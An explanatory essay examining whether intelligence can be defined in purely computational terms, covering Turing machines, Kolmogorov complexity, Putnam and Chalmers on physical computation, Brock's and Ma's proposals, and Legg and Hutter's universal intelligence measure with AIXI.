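# Can intelligence be defined in purely computational terms, from minimal cognition to superintelligence?

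## What a computational definition of intelligence has to achieve

A computational definition of intelligence uses only concepts from the theory of computation, such as programs, inputs and outputs, description length, and the time and memory a process takes. Some researchers hope that one such definition can cover a bacterium, a person and a machine far more capable than any person. The best-known attempt comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they wanted a measure that would apply to humans, animals and machines, and they score an agent by how well it does across all computable environments.

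People want a single definition of intelligence because they already compare machines with humans. Anyone who says that a machine has overtaken human intelligence places the two on a common scale, and tests designed for one kind of subject do not provide one. An IQ score, for instance, measures how far a person is from the average human test-taker. Joseph Chen (2026) points out in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that a rise from 50 to 55 might be a large advance for a machine but look trivial on the human scale. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), treats AI progress as movement along a "continuum of machine intelligence", which runs through the human level to a theoretical endpoint called Universal AI. If there is such a continuum, it should extend downwards as well. Bacteria are a useful case because they share no language, schooling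 or nervous system with the people who write the tests, so a definition that covers them is unlikely to depend on human habits without anyone noticing.

Intelligence in this sense means the capacity to achieve many goals, or to learn many tasks, in many environments. Cognition is a wider term that includes perceiving, remembering and deciding, whether an organism does them well or badly. Intelligence concerns how much the organism can achieve by them. Skill is narrower than intelligence. Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best human players at chess and Go, but Chen notes that neither could solve a problem outside its own game. Consciousness, meaning subjective experience, is also distinct from intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted with his comments in *AI as IA* (2025), expressly leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious.

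### Computation and description length

Alan Turing described his abstract machines in 1936 to settle whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is derivable. He showed that no procedure can. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule specifies the symbol to print, the move to make and the next state, given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. The machine prints 0 in state 1, moves right and goes to state 2, where it prints 1, moves right and returns to state 1, so it writes 0101… forever if it starts in state 1 on a blank tape.

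Another machine in the same article adds two numbers. It represents a number n by n + 1 strokes, so 3 and 4 appear as a block of four strokes and a block of five, with one gap between them. The machine erases the leftmost stroke, fills the gap with a stroke, then returns and erases one more from the left. This leaves eight strokes, which represent 7. With four working states, the machine can add any two numbers.

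A list of rules is a string of symbols, and Turing used this to design a universal machine, which can carry out the steps of any other Turing machine from a description of it. His code turns the rule "in state 2 on a blank square, print 1, move right, go to state 1" into the letters DAADDCRDA, and those letters into the number 311332531. The universal machine keeps the other machine's rules on one part of its tape and a running record of that machine's tape, head position and state on another. At each step it finds the rule that matches the latest entry in the record and writes the next entry. Given the two-state machine's rules, it also produces 0101….

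The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, meaning roughly one that a finite number of exact instructions can specify. For example, a clerk with pencil and paper can find out whether 91 is prime by trying 2, 3, 5 and 7 (7 × 13 = 91, so it is not). The thesis implies that some Turing machine can do the same for any number. Nobody has proved the thesis, since "effective" is an informal word, and *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) warns that writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand it. The thesis concerns what rule-following procedures can compute, so we need separate evidence to determine whether a brain or a bacterium does anything beyond computing.

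The thesis also ignores how much time and memory a computation takes. Turing's machines have unlimited tape and unlimited time, and some functions they compute would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. If intelligence were defined only by what a system can compute, a system that took a billion years to answer a question would count as just as intelligent as one that gave the same answer in a second.

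Universal machines also provide a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine, the reference machine, print x and stop. A million digits of 0101… have low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. K(x) is awkward to build a measure on because its value varies with the reference machine and no program can compute it for every x. Some candidates for the shortest program never finish, and no general method can tell these apart from slow ones.

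### The two ends of the scale

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good described the top of the scale as an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Good argued that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument depends on the word "all", because a machine that surpassed everyone at everything except engineering would not start this sequence.

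Bostrom's 2014 definition is slightly weaker than Good's. In the wording quoted in *AI as IA*, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. Genewein and colleagues require a system to be more capable than large organisations of people, so a machine could meet Good's definition and still fall short of theirs.

None of these statements gives a unit of measurement or defines "far" or "greatly". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* criticises Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil for seeming to assume, without much discussion, that intelligence is one-dimensional. The criticism has less force against the claim that a machine could beat people in each domain separately, which could be true even if no single scale existed. But calling one superintelligence twice as intelligent as another, or even somewhat more intelligent,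 requires a way to combine the domains. At the other extreme, some researchers count behaviour as simple as a bacterium steering towards food as minimal cognition.

### What makes a definition satisfactory

In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves a scientific purpose. Zoologists, for example, replaced the old concept of fish, roughly anything that lives in the sea, with one that excludes whales and seals. Carnap was addressing a dispute over the word "probability", and he held that, strictly speaking, asking whether an explication is right or wrong "makes no good sense". Disputes over definitions of intelligence are similar, but people often argue as though one definition must be true.

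*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats Turing's account of computability as a model case because it replaced the informal concept of an "effective procedure" with an exact one. The paper finds it harder to do this for "feasible procedure". Intelligence could turn out to resemble either concept.

Carnap judged an explication by four criteria. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one. The rules for its use should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that it appears in many general laws. It should also be as simple as the other three criteria permit. He added that quantities such as temperature tend to be more fruitful than comparisons such as "warmer", and comparisons more fruitful than classifications such as "warm". But a quantitative concept can still be unfruitful. Psychologists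 had constructed exact tests whose scores appeared in no general laws, and had then dropped the concepts.

Carnap concluded that people had been using the word "probability" for two concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may also refer to two concepts, perhaps doing well now and learning quickly. If so, no single definition, however exact, will cover both.

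The AI researcher Pei Wang brought the four criteria to bear on intelligence in 2019. Chen has since applied them to six definitions, with these results:

| Intelligence as | Main merit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Tests exist, and scores correlate with school results | Excludes infants, people who cannot read and all animals |
| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers use benchmarks | "Complex" has no fixed meaning across people and machines |
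| Maximising reward | Simple, and fruitful in machine learning | People and machines want different things, so their rewards do not compare |
| Adapting to environments | Closest to agreement among experts | Too broad, since bacteria and viruses adapt |
| Learning efficiently | Directs attention to the process of learning | Children learn faster than adults, so intelligence would fall with age |
| Predicting | Easy to test, and explains much of what the others describe | A weather-forecasting system would qualify |

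Prediction did best, but Chen thinks it leaves out action. If intelligence were prediction alone, two people who both foresee rain would count as equally intelligent, even if only one takes an umbrella. He therefore extends the definition to "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

The ranking is Chen's own judgement, and parts of it follow from his purpose of comparing people with AI systems. That is why he treats the inclusion of bacteria as a fault in the adaptation view, where he also places Legg and Hutter. His objection fits a concept that sorts things into intelligent and unintelligent. A scale meant to begin with bacteria can include them as long as they score low, just as a block of ice still has a temperature.

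Chen's own definition also faces an objection he raises against defining intelligence as problem solving. A man inside a strong, fast robot solves more problems than he would on foot, but nobody would call him cleverer for it. He would also benefit more from his predictions. Chen proposes testing subjects in simulated worlds that equalise motor skill, which removes the robot's advantage from the test but doesn't change the definition. What benefits a subject also depends on what it values, and Chen accepts that this introduces a subjective element.

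He also concludes that current AI systems do not yet count as intelligent, partly because they mostly react to inputs in a single step. That description fits an image classifier but is a poor fit for the AI runs that Genewein and colleagues mention, one of which moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

### Four checks and five test cases

For a definition that has to be computational and has to span the whole range, Carnap's criteria come down to four checks.

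1. Does it say exactly what to measure? Two people who apply it independently should agree on what counts as the system, its inputs, its outputs and its success.
2. Does it cover the whole scale with one meaning? Chen asks that "more intelligent" mean the same thing between two AI agents as between two people, and the demand extends to bacteria.
3. Does it avoid arbitrary choices? A choice does damage when another, equally defensible one would reverse the ranking. The reference machine behind K(x) is an obvious suspect. So is any preference for simple environments: *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the rule of favouring simpler hypotheses, as a motive for their formula.
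4. Does it yield claims that evidence could refute? This requires tests that somebody can afford to run, and results that carry over to the world outside. A high IQ score from a machine that met similar questions in its training data carries over poorly.

Five cases, some of them deliberately dull, show where a definition passes or fails.

A lookup table stores an answer for each input it accepts and only retrieves that answer. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. Within that range it gives the same answers as the four-state adding machine, but it has no entry for 1,000 + 1. A definition based only on answers will give the two the same score until a tester tries a number outside the range.

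A thermostat has a goal, senses its surroundings, acts on them and nearly always succeeds. A definition of intelligence should not rank it high for that, because reliability is not intelligence. A bacterium is a harder case because, like the thermostat, it senses a quantity and corrects its course. If the bacterium is to score higher, the definition must include a reason that was settled before anyone considered which answer seems right.

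A definition that covers everything from minimal cognition to superintelligence has to fit the ordinary use of the word "intelligence" for people. If it implies that people who cannot read have no intelligence, or that intelligence declines steadily from childhood, then it measures something other than what the word has meant, and being exact does little to make up for that.

The last case is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, and the difficulty here is marking its answers. Chen observes that examiners would need problems whose solutions they do not know in order to tell two very able systems apart. Some of these problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Anyone can multiply the proposed factors of a very large number, and a program can verify a formal proof line by line. Others, such as how to run an economy over thirty years, have no quick check,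 so examiners would have to wait for the results before they could judge a claim of superhuman ability.

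## Deciding what counts as computation

The claim that intelligence is a kind of computation means little until we know which physical things compute. If only calculators and computers do, the claim is bold when applied to bacteria and people, and it may be false. If everything computes, the claim holds for bacteria and people, but rocks compute as well. The mathematical theory of computation can't settle which things do, because it deals with abstract machines and contains no rule for deciding when a physical system implements one.

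### How a rock could run any program

One simple rule is that a physical system carries out a computation if we can match its states, step by step, to those of an abstract machine. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed this in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates it with a rock in the morning sun, which warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, so by Putnam's rule it carries out the computation of a machine that alternates between 0 and 1.

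In 1988 Putnam used this oddity to argue against the view that having a mind consists in running the right program. David Chalmers sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). It concerns finite-state automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states and a rule for what follows each state. The simplest kind has no input.

1. Radiation and gravity from outside constantly affect a rock, so its complete physical state is never exactly the same twice.
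2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. Let s₁ be the set of all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. No state belongs to two sets.
3. Choose any automaton, for example one that alternates between A and B and so goes through ABABABA.
4. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
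5. Match a to A and b to B. The rock goes through ABABABA, and the laws of physics took it from each state to the next, so it implements the automaton.

The same steps work for any ordinary object and any automaton without input. John Searle similarly claimed, in less detail, that his wall runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. Unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that everything performs every computation, implies that a rock runs whatever program makes a person intelligent.

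Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock doesn't produce the right outputs. He argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside. Chalmers describes two machines that print 0 in response to every number. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. If Putnam is right, there is no real difference between their computations, and nobody could define intelligence by its inner workings.

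### Why the parts matter

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock did, while an automaton's rules also cover what it would have done in other circumstances. A rock at temperature T might have cooled in the evening instead of warming. The automaton may also have a rule, such as "C leads to D", that was not used between 12:00 and 12:07, and nothing in the rock corresponds to it. A videotape of a person's life also goes through the right sequence, but it couldn't have responded to different inputs.

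This requirement suits intelligence particularly well, because an ability concerns what a system would do in many environments, most of which it never encounters. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that every open system implements an automaton's trace (the sequence of states in a single run) over a limited time. This may matter to someone who thinks one run is enough for conscious experience, but it matters much less for intelligence, because an ability covers more than a single run.

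Chalmers also shows that his objection isn't enough on its own. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can match the clock's states with the dial at 1 to one run of an automaton that takes no input, match its states with the dial at 2 to a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and continue until we have covered every state. All these transitions are reliable, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton of this kind. If the object also keeps a record of its inputs, it similarly implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs as the object. The machine that only prints 0 would then count as a prime-tester if someone added a dial and a recorder.

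His solution is to require each state to have internal structure. A state of his "combinatorial-state automaton" has several components, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the rules specify. Three components with ten possible values each give 1,000 combinations, and the system must be one that would respond correctly to any of them. A system could fake this only if each region stored the previous contents of all the others. With three components, such a system would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

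Chalmers admits that such fakes remain logically possible. He also worries that his rule may exclude some real computers because they move stored values around in memory. But his reply blocks the claim that a rock runs every program.

Chalmers accepts that every system, even a rock, implements at least some trivial automaton, a view known as limited pancomputationalism. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, note that people usually take this consequence to trivialise the idea of physical computation. Defenders reply that a rock and a laptop perform very different computations, and that the explanation lies in this difference. On this view, "intelligence is computation" means that intelligence is a certain kind of computation, and a definition still has to specify which kind.

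### Stricter accounts

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini wants a definition of computing that excludes rocks altogether. The Brains Blog's *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015) presents his mechanistic account, which is meant to do this without requiring computers to manipulate representations. On this account, a computing system must be a mechanism whose organised parts have functions, and one of the system's own functions must be to process something according to rules. The rules must not depend on the material, so the same computation could take place in gears, relays or transistors.

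On Piccinini's account, a rock doesn't compute because its parts have no functions. A stomach's parts do have functions, but digestion depends on particular chemicals, so a stomach presumably fails the requirement that computation not depend on a particular material. A pocket calculator meets both requirements. The account also allows for mistakes. If a broken calculator gives 8 for 3 + 4, Piccinini can say that it computed wrongly, whereas on a purely causal account it has successfully computed some other function.

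Shagrir argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that laptops and nervous systems compute because they have semantic properties, which stomachs, hurricanes and rocks lack. Piccinini's account excludes rocks by appealing to function, and Shagrir's does so by appealing to meaning. Both function and meaning come from outside the theory of computation, so a definition of intelligence that relied on either would not be purely computational.

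Some physicists regard the universe itself as a computer, a view called pancomputationalism. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin proposed that it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update according to their neighbours' states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little evidence for this, and points out that a program can simulate a hurricane without the hurricane being a computer. Michael Timothy Bennett's formal theory of intelligence nevertheless starts from a form of pancomputationalism, which shows that a theory can build on the idea without first settling what the universe is made of.

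### The centrifugal governor

A centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the centrifugal governor of a steam engine in the 1990s to suggest that cognition might not be computation. A computer doing the governor's job would measure the engine's speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and then adjust the valve. The governor doesn't work through these steps. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other, and van Gelder thought that differential equations describe this better than a program does. If brains work in a similar way, it is a mistake to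 explain them in terms of programs.

Müller and Hoffmann hold that the governor is not a computer, even though a computer could replace it. The roboticist Oliver Brock (2024) disagrees with them in *Intelligence as Computation*. He thinks both devices compute, though in different ways, because he finds it implausible that only one would compute when they perform the same function.

The argument is weak as it stands, because a candle and a light bulb can both light a room, but only the bulb is electrical. Brock accepts that the two governors work differently, so part of the disagreement is over how widely to use the word "computation". On Piccinini's account, the governor is a doubtful case. Its parts have functions, but its job is to let through the right amount of steam, which is hard to separate from the material. The verdict matters little for a measure of ability, because the governor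 would get the same low score whether or not we called it a computer. It regulates one quantity under a narrow range of conditions, much as a thermostat does.

### Brock's intelligent computations

Brock's broader target is the habit of dividing intelligence between brain and body. Researchers write of "embodied", "physical" and "morphological" intelligence as if the brain were not part of the body. He proposes to ask how a process computes instead of where it happens, and distinguishes several paradigms:

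| Paradigm | What it uses | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Switches in semiconductors | General and easy to program | Limited parallel processing |
| Analog | Continuous quantities such as voltage | Fast, suits differential equations | Imprecise and sensitive to noise |
| Mechanical | Forces, joints and materials | Handles the physical world's uncertainty | Hard to reprogram |
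| Neural | Neurons, biological or artificial | Finds patterns in data | Needs much data and energy |

Brock adds quantum computation and morphological computation, which relies on flexible materials and usually works alongside a digital or neural controller. In one of his examples, a soft robotic hand relies mostly on the give in its fingers to turn an object in its grasp, with almost no digital computation. He thinks all the paradigms can probably compute the same functions in principle. They differ in efficiency, so an agent that combines them can do more with the same resources.

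Brock counts a physical process as computation only if it contributes to an agent's behaviour. He is replying to the objection that if fingers compute, everything does, and the word becomes empty. Gas clouds in a distant galaxy don't affect a robot, so they compute nothing for that robot. At one point he also requires that someone deliberately included the process, which works for robots but not for bacteria, since nobody designed them. Without that condition, the criterion covers bacteria but also counts the chemistry that powers their movement as computation.

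Brock also argues that sorting processes into paradigms narrows the field. The sorting can't narrow it much, because in his own table mechanical computation uses, in principle, all of physics. Finally, he rejects the requirement that people be able to say in advance what a system will compute. The philosopher Jack Copeland used a similar requirement against Putnam, whose mapping depends on knowing the answer beforehand. Brock can do without the requirement because a soft hand helps a robot whether or not anyone has a mathematical description of the hand. But without such a description, we can't say which program the hand runs, how long that program is or how many steps it takes.

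Brock's use of "computation" is therefore meaningful, because it separates processes that matter to an agent from those that don't. But it also makes "intelligence is computation" close to "intelligent behaviour has physical causes", which most scientists already believe. The interest of his view therefore lies almost entirely in his further claim that intelligence is a subset of computations distinguished by special principles. He suggests three candidates for these principles.

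Animals combine neural and mechanical computation, and Brock suspects that intelligence may require such a mixture of paradigms. He says all biological intelligence combines these two, although elsewhere he allows for intelligence in cells, which have no neurons. He also accepts that one paradigm might be enough if we fully understood intelligence.

**Diverse, active interaction between components.** Software engineers usually keep the parts of a program separate and the connections between them simple. Brock thinks this makes systems brittle, because adapting to a new situation may require changes in many parts at once. He cites an experiment in which researchers attached an eye to a tadpole's tail. The eye connected with the nervous system, and the tadpole began to change its behaviour in response to light the eye received. He also cites cells that assemble different proteins from the same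 genetic information. Both examples show flexibility in living tissue, but plant cells also assemble proteins this way, so that ability doesn't distinguish intelligent organisms from others.

Brock links this principle to Kolmogorov complexity, noting that an intelligent agent's program is much simpler than the behaviour it can produce. The same is true of a thermostat in changeable weather. Its rule fits in one line, but a year's record of when it switched on and off may be long and irregular, and that complexity comes from the weather.

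**Computation shared with the environment.** Brock proposes that intelligent behaviour may depend on using the surroundings as part of the computation, and that this is easier when the agent and its surroundings operate under the same paradigm. A hand and a cup, for instance, both obey mechanics. This may explain skilled movement, but it makes intelligence harder to score. If someone does a sum with pencil and paper, an examiner has to decide whether the paper counts as part of the person or part of the test.

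Brock concedes that his view "cannot be called a definition" because important information is still missing. There may be many more principles, and different intelligent agents may rely on different ones. If no fixed set emerges, he would fall back on saying that intelligence is just a form of complex computation. For now, two people who applied his view to a new machine could disagree about whether it was intelligent and have no agreed way to settle it.

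### Parsimony and self-consistency

Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022), in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, also look for principles inside the system, but theirs come with a quantity to calculate. The principle of parsimony concerns what to learn, and holds that an intelligent system should find the simple structure in its observations and store it compactly. For example, photographs of a rotating pen may each have millions of pixels, but only the pen's angle changes between them, so they all lie on a single curve in the space of possible images.

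Kolmogorov complexity would be one way to measure compactness, but Ma and colleagues reject it because nobody can compute it efficiently and the shortest description may have no useful structure. They use a quantity called rate reduction instead:

ΔR = R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z)

Z is the system's internal representation of its data. R(Z) is roughly the number of bits needed to encode an item to a given precision when all classes share one code, and Rᶜ(Z) is the average number when each class has its own code. The difference between R(Z) and Rᶜ(Z) is large when each class is compact and the classes lie along independent directions. For data with a suitable shape, a simple formula gives the value.

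Compactness alone could discard too much information. A system might represent every photograph of a dog by the same point, which would be enough to label each one "dog" but not to recall what it looked like. Self-consistency guards against this. The system encodes an image, reconstructs it from the code and encodes the reconstruction. It then compares the two codes, adjusting the encoder to detect differences and the decoder to remove them. Self-consistency isn't enough either, since a system that memorised every image would pass. Ma and colleagues say that a photographic memory is not intelligence, and the same is true of the lookup table.

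In one experiment, Ma and colleagues gave their system 50,000 unlabeled images from ten categories, and its representations formed groups that matched the categories. This is good evidence that the method finds structure in images, but weaker evidence that it captures intelligence in general. The mathematical proof that the method finds the right solution covers only data lying on flat subspaces, and Ma and colleagues concede that their principles may not explain logical and symbolic reasoning.

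Ma and colleagues' proposal is more exact than Brock's, but rate reduction measures the quality of a representation, and a good representation doesn't guarantee success in reaching goals. It's also unclear what would refute their larger theory. They criticise the usual brute-force training of neural networks, yet argue that the most successful networks work because their layers approximate the compression that parsimony requires. A capable network trained in the usual way could therefore be evidence for their theory as easily as against it.

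### Mechanism or behaviour

Brock prefers to define intelligence by mechanism because behaviour varies endlessly with the environment, while the mechanism that produces it is limited. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, argue for defining it by behaviour. They borrow from black-box testing in software engineering, where a tester supplies inputs and checks outputs without seeing the code. They argue that theories of how humans and animals think may not suit machines, just as a biologist's account of swimming doesn't suit submarines. A definition by behaviour also prevents people from dismissing a machine merely because it doesn't think as humans do.

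Sritriratanarak and Garcia divide intelligence into knowledge, reasoning and learning, and combine these in a formula. It adds up how closely the system's internal model matches the world, how near its plans come to the goal relative to the time spent choosing them, and how much both improve with experience. But a tester can't see a system's internal model from outside, so the formula departs from the black-box principle it was meant to express. They also acknowledge that they haven't described how to measure its terms.

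Another problem is that nothing in the formula justifies one set of weights over another. Suppose one system scores 0.9 for knowledge and 0.3 for planning, a second scores 0.5 and 0.6, and they are equal in everything else. With equal weights, the first scores higher on these two abilities, 1.2 to 1.1. If planning counts double, the second scores higher, 1.7 to 1.5.

These are faults in one formula, and a stricter behavioural definition could avoid them. The main advantage of such a definition is that it needs no theory of which physical processes compute. Putnam himself accepted that we can't assign inputs and outputs to an object as freely as internal states, so we can't make a rock pass a test by reinterpreting its internal states. An examiner still has to decide where the system ends. Shagrir argues that current theories allow one physical system to implement several complex automata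 at once, and a computer running two AI programs needs a separate score for each.

Behaviour alone can't reveal how a system got its answers. It can't distinguish the two machines that always print 0, but this hardly matters for ability, because a calculation that never affects the output achieves nothing. The lookup table is a more serious problem. Testing whether a system learns will expose an ordinary table, since its answers don't improve, but not a table that lists a response to every possible history of inputs, including the histories in which a learner would have improved. However, even with only two possible inputs at each step, such a table needs more than 10³⁰ entries to cover 100 steps. A limit on memory therefore rules it out without anyone having to look inside the system, and memory is already a computational notion.

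Knowing the mechanism is still useful as evidence. Anyone who has read the rules of the four-state adding machine knows that it will add numbers nobody has tried, while someone who has seen only its answers has to guess. But if the definition includes the mechanism, a machine that achieves more than any person in every field could fail to count as intelligent because it works in an unexpected way. A definition based on behaviour avoids that result, but it must specify which environments to test and how much success in each should count.

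## Scoring an agent over all computable environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter would test an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, such as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". These definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. The individual can do well or badly, so it must have goals. Most of the definitions also stress learning or adapting, which would be unnecessary if the individual fully understood its situation in advance. Legg and Hutter condense these ideas into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

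### From the sentence to a formula

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. Formally, an agent is any rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment is a similar rule for observations and rewards.

Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the result of the toss is the observation and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, a guess of one head is right half the time, while zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count of the results can do better than one who always guesses one.

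Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that every agent understands instructions. A trainer can't tell a dog what to do, but can give it a treat when it does the right thing. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns the reward, such as winning at chess or finding the way out of a maze.

Next we need to measure success in a single environment. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn. Another spends 80 turns exploring, earns 0.2 a turn on average, and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns the first has 900 and the second has 936. If the game never ends, both totals grow without limit, so we can't rank the agents by their final totals.

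The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.95 for each turn of delay. But an agent that discounts at this rate looks only about 20 turns ahead, which is too few for some tasks, and the definition would depend on an arbitrary choice of rate. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The expected total for agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), then lies between 0 and 1, and each environment's reward schedule determines how much speed matters. The coin game qualifies if the prize starts at 50 cents and halves each round, but not if it stays at a dollar forever.

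The environments must also be computable, since otherwise no computer could run them as tests. They can still involve chance, because a short program can calculate the odds for a series of fair coin tosses even though no program can predict the results.

Finally, the results have to be combined. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give each one a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits on the reference machine. Each additional bit halves the weight. They use a type of machine on which no complete program is the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1. An agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

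Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments.

The argument for giving simple environments more weight is Occam's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but then gives 58. The examiner marks 58 wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated. Legg and Hutter also imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Anyone who says yes gets the note. A sensible player learns to say yes every time, but on the thirteenth note the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want to credit choices that are likely to succeed given the evidence, and they think that averaging over environments, with more weight on simple ones,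 does this.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor. The number series shows what examiners expect, not that the world favours simple patterns. However, some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many positive weights can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. Halving the weight for each extra bit is much harder to justify.

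The weights also depend on an environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. An environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does would still have a low weight if it produced very complicated observations.

### A specialist beats a generalist

Suppose there were only three environments.

| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | Specialist earns | Generalist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
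| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Score Υ | | | 0.25 | about 0.244 |

The specialist scores higher, although it fails completely in two of the three environments. With equal weights, it would average 0.33 against the generalist's 0.6. The informal definition includes the phrase "a wide range of environments", but the formula doesn't require an agent to succeed in more than one. Legg and Hutter argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it can only play chess. This argument depends on chess being fairly complex, since a specialist in something very simple loses much less.

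The generalist does better when there are more environments. A fourth one with a complexity of 6 bits has a weight of 0.015625, and if the generalist scores 0.6 there and the specialist scores 0, the generalist wins by 0.253 to 0.25. Many simple environments also have near opposites. If one rewards the agent for going up, another that is about as simple rewards it for going down. An agent that always goes up gets full reward in the first and none in the second, while one that tries both directions and sticks with the rewarded one can do well in each. The full measure therefore tends to favour agents that learn, but it doesn't guarantee that a broadly capable agent will beat a narrow one. When the margin is small, the choice of reference machine can also change the winner. If environment A took 3 bits instead of 2, as it might on another machine, the generalist would win by 0.169 to 0.125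 even without the fourth environment.

### Why AIXI has the highest score

AIXI is Hutter's theoretical agent for an unknown environment that is assumed only to be computable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations and rewards, drops those that conflict with what has happened so far, and gives more weight to shorter ones. It works out the expected future reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one.

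With the three environments above, AIXI would begin by giving A a probability of about 62%, B 31% and C 8%, in proportion to their weights. If the first observation was impossible in A, AIXI would drop A and raise B to 80% and C to 20%. It would then choose the action with the best average result over B and C, counting B four times as heavily as C. It might choose an action that brought no immediate reward but showed which of the two environments it was in, if knowing this would lead to more reward later.

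AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Suppose someone picks an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and doesn't tell the agent which one it is. (If the weights add up to less than 1, there is some chance that no environment is picked and the agent gets no reward.) The agent's expected reward equals Υ(π), and AIXI is by definition the agent that maximises this expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a general version of this result unsurprising, since it follows from how Legg and Hutter defined the score. They had derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter built around AIXI.

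AIXI's top score is therefore no evidence that the measure captures intelligence. Hutter's proof that AIXI approaches the best possible performance in every environment where a general agent can do so is a better argument. The condition matters because in some environments a single wrong move at the start loses everything, so an agent that learns from the mistake learns too late. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still use this theory in 2026 to describe the upper end of machine intelligence.

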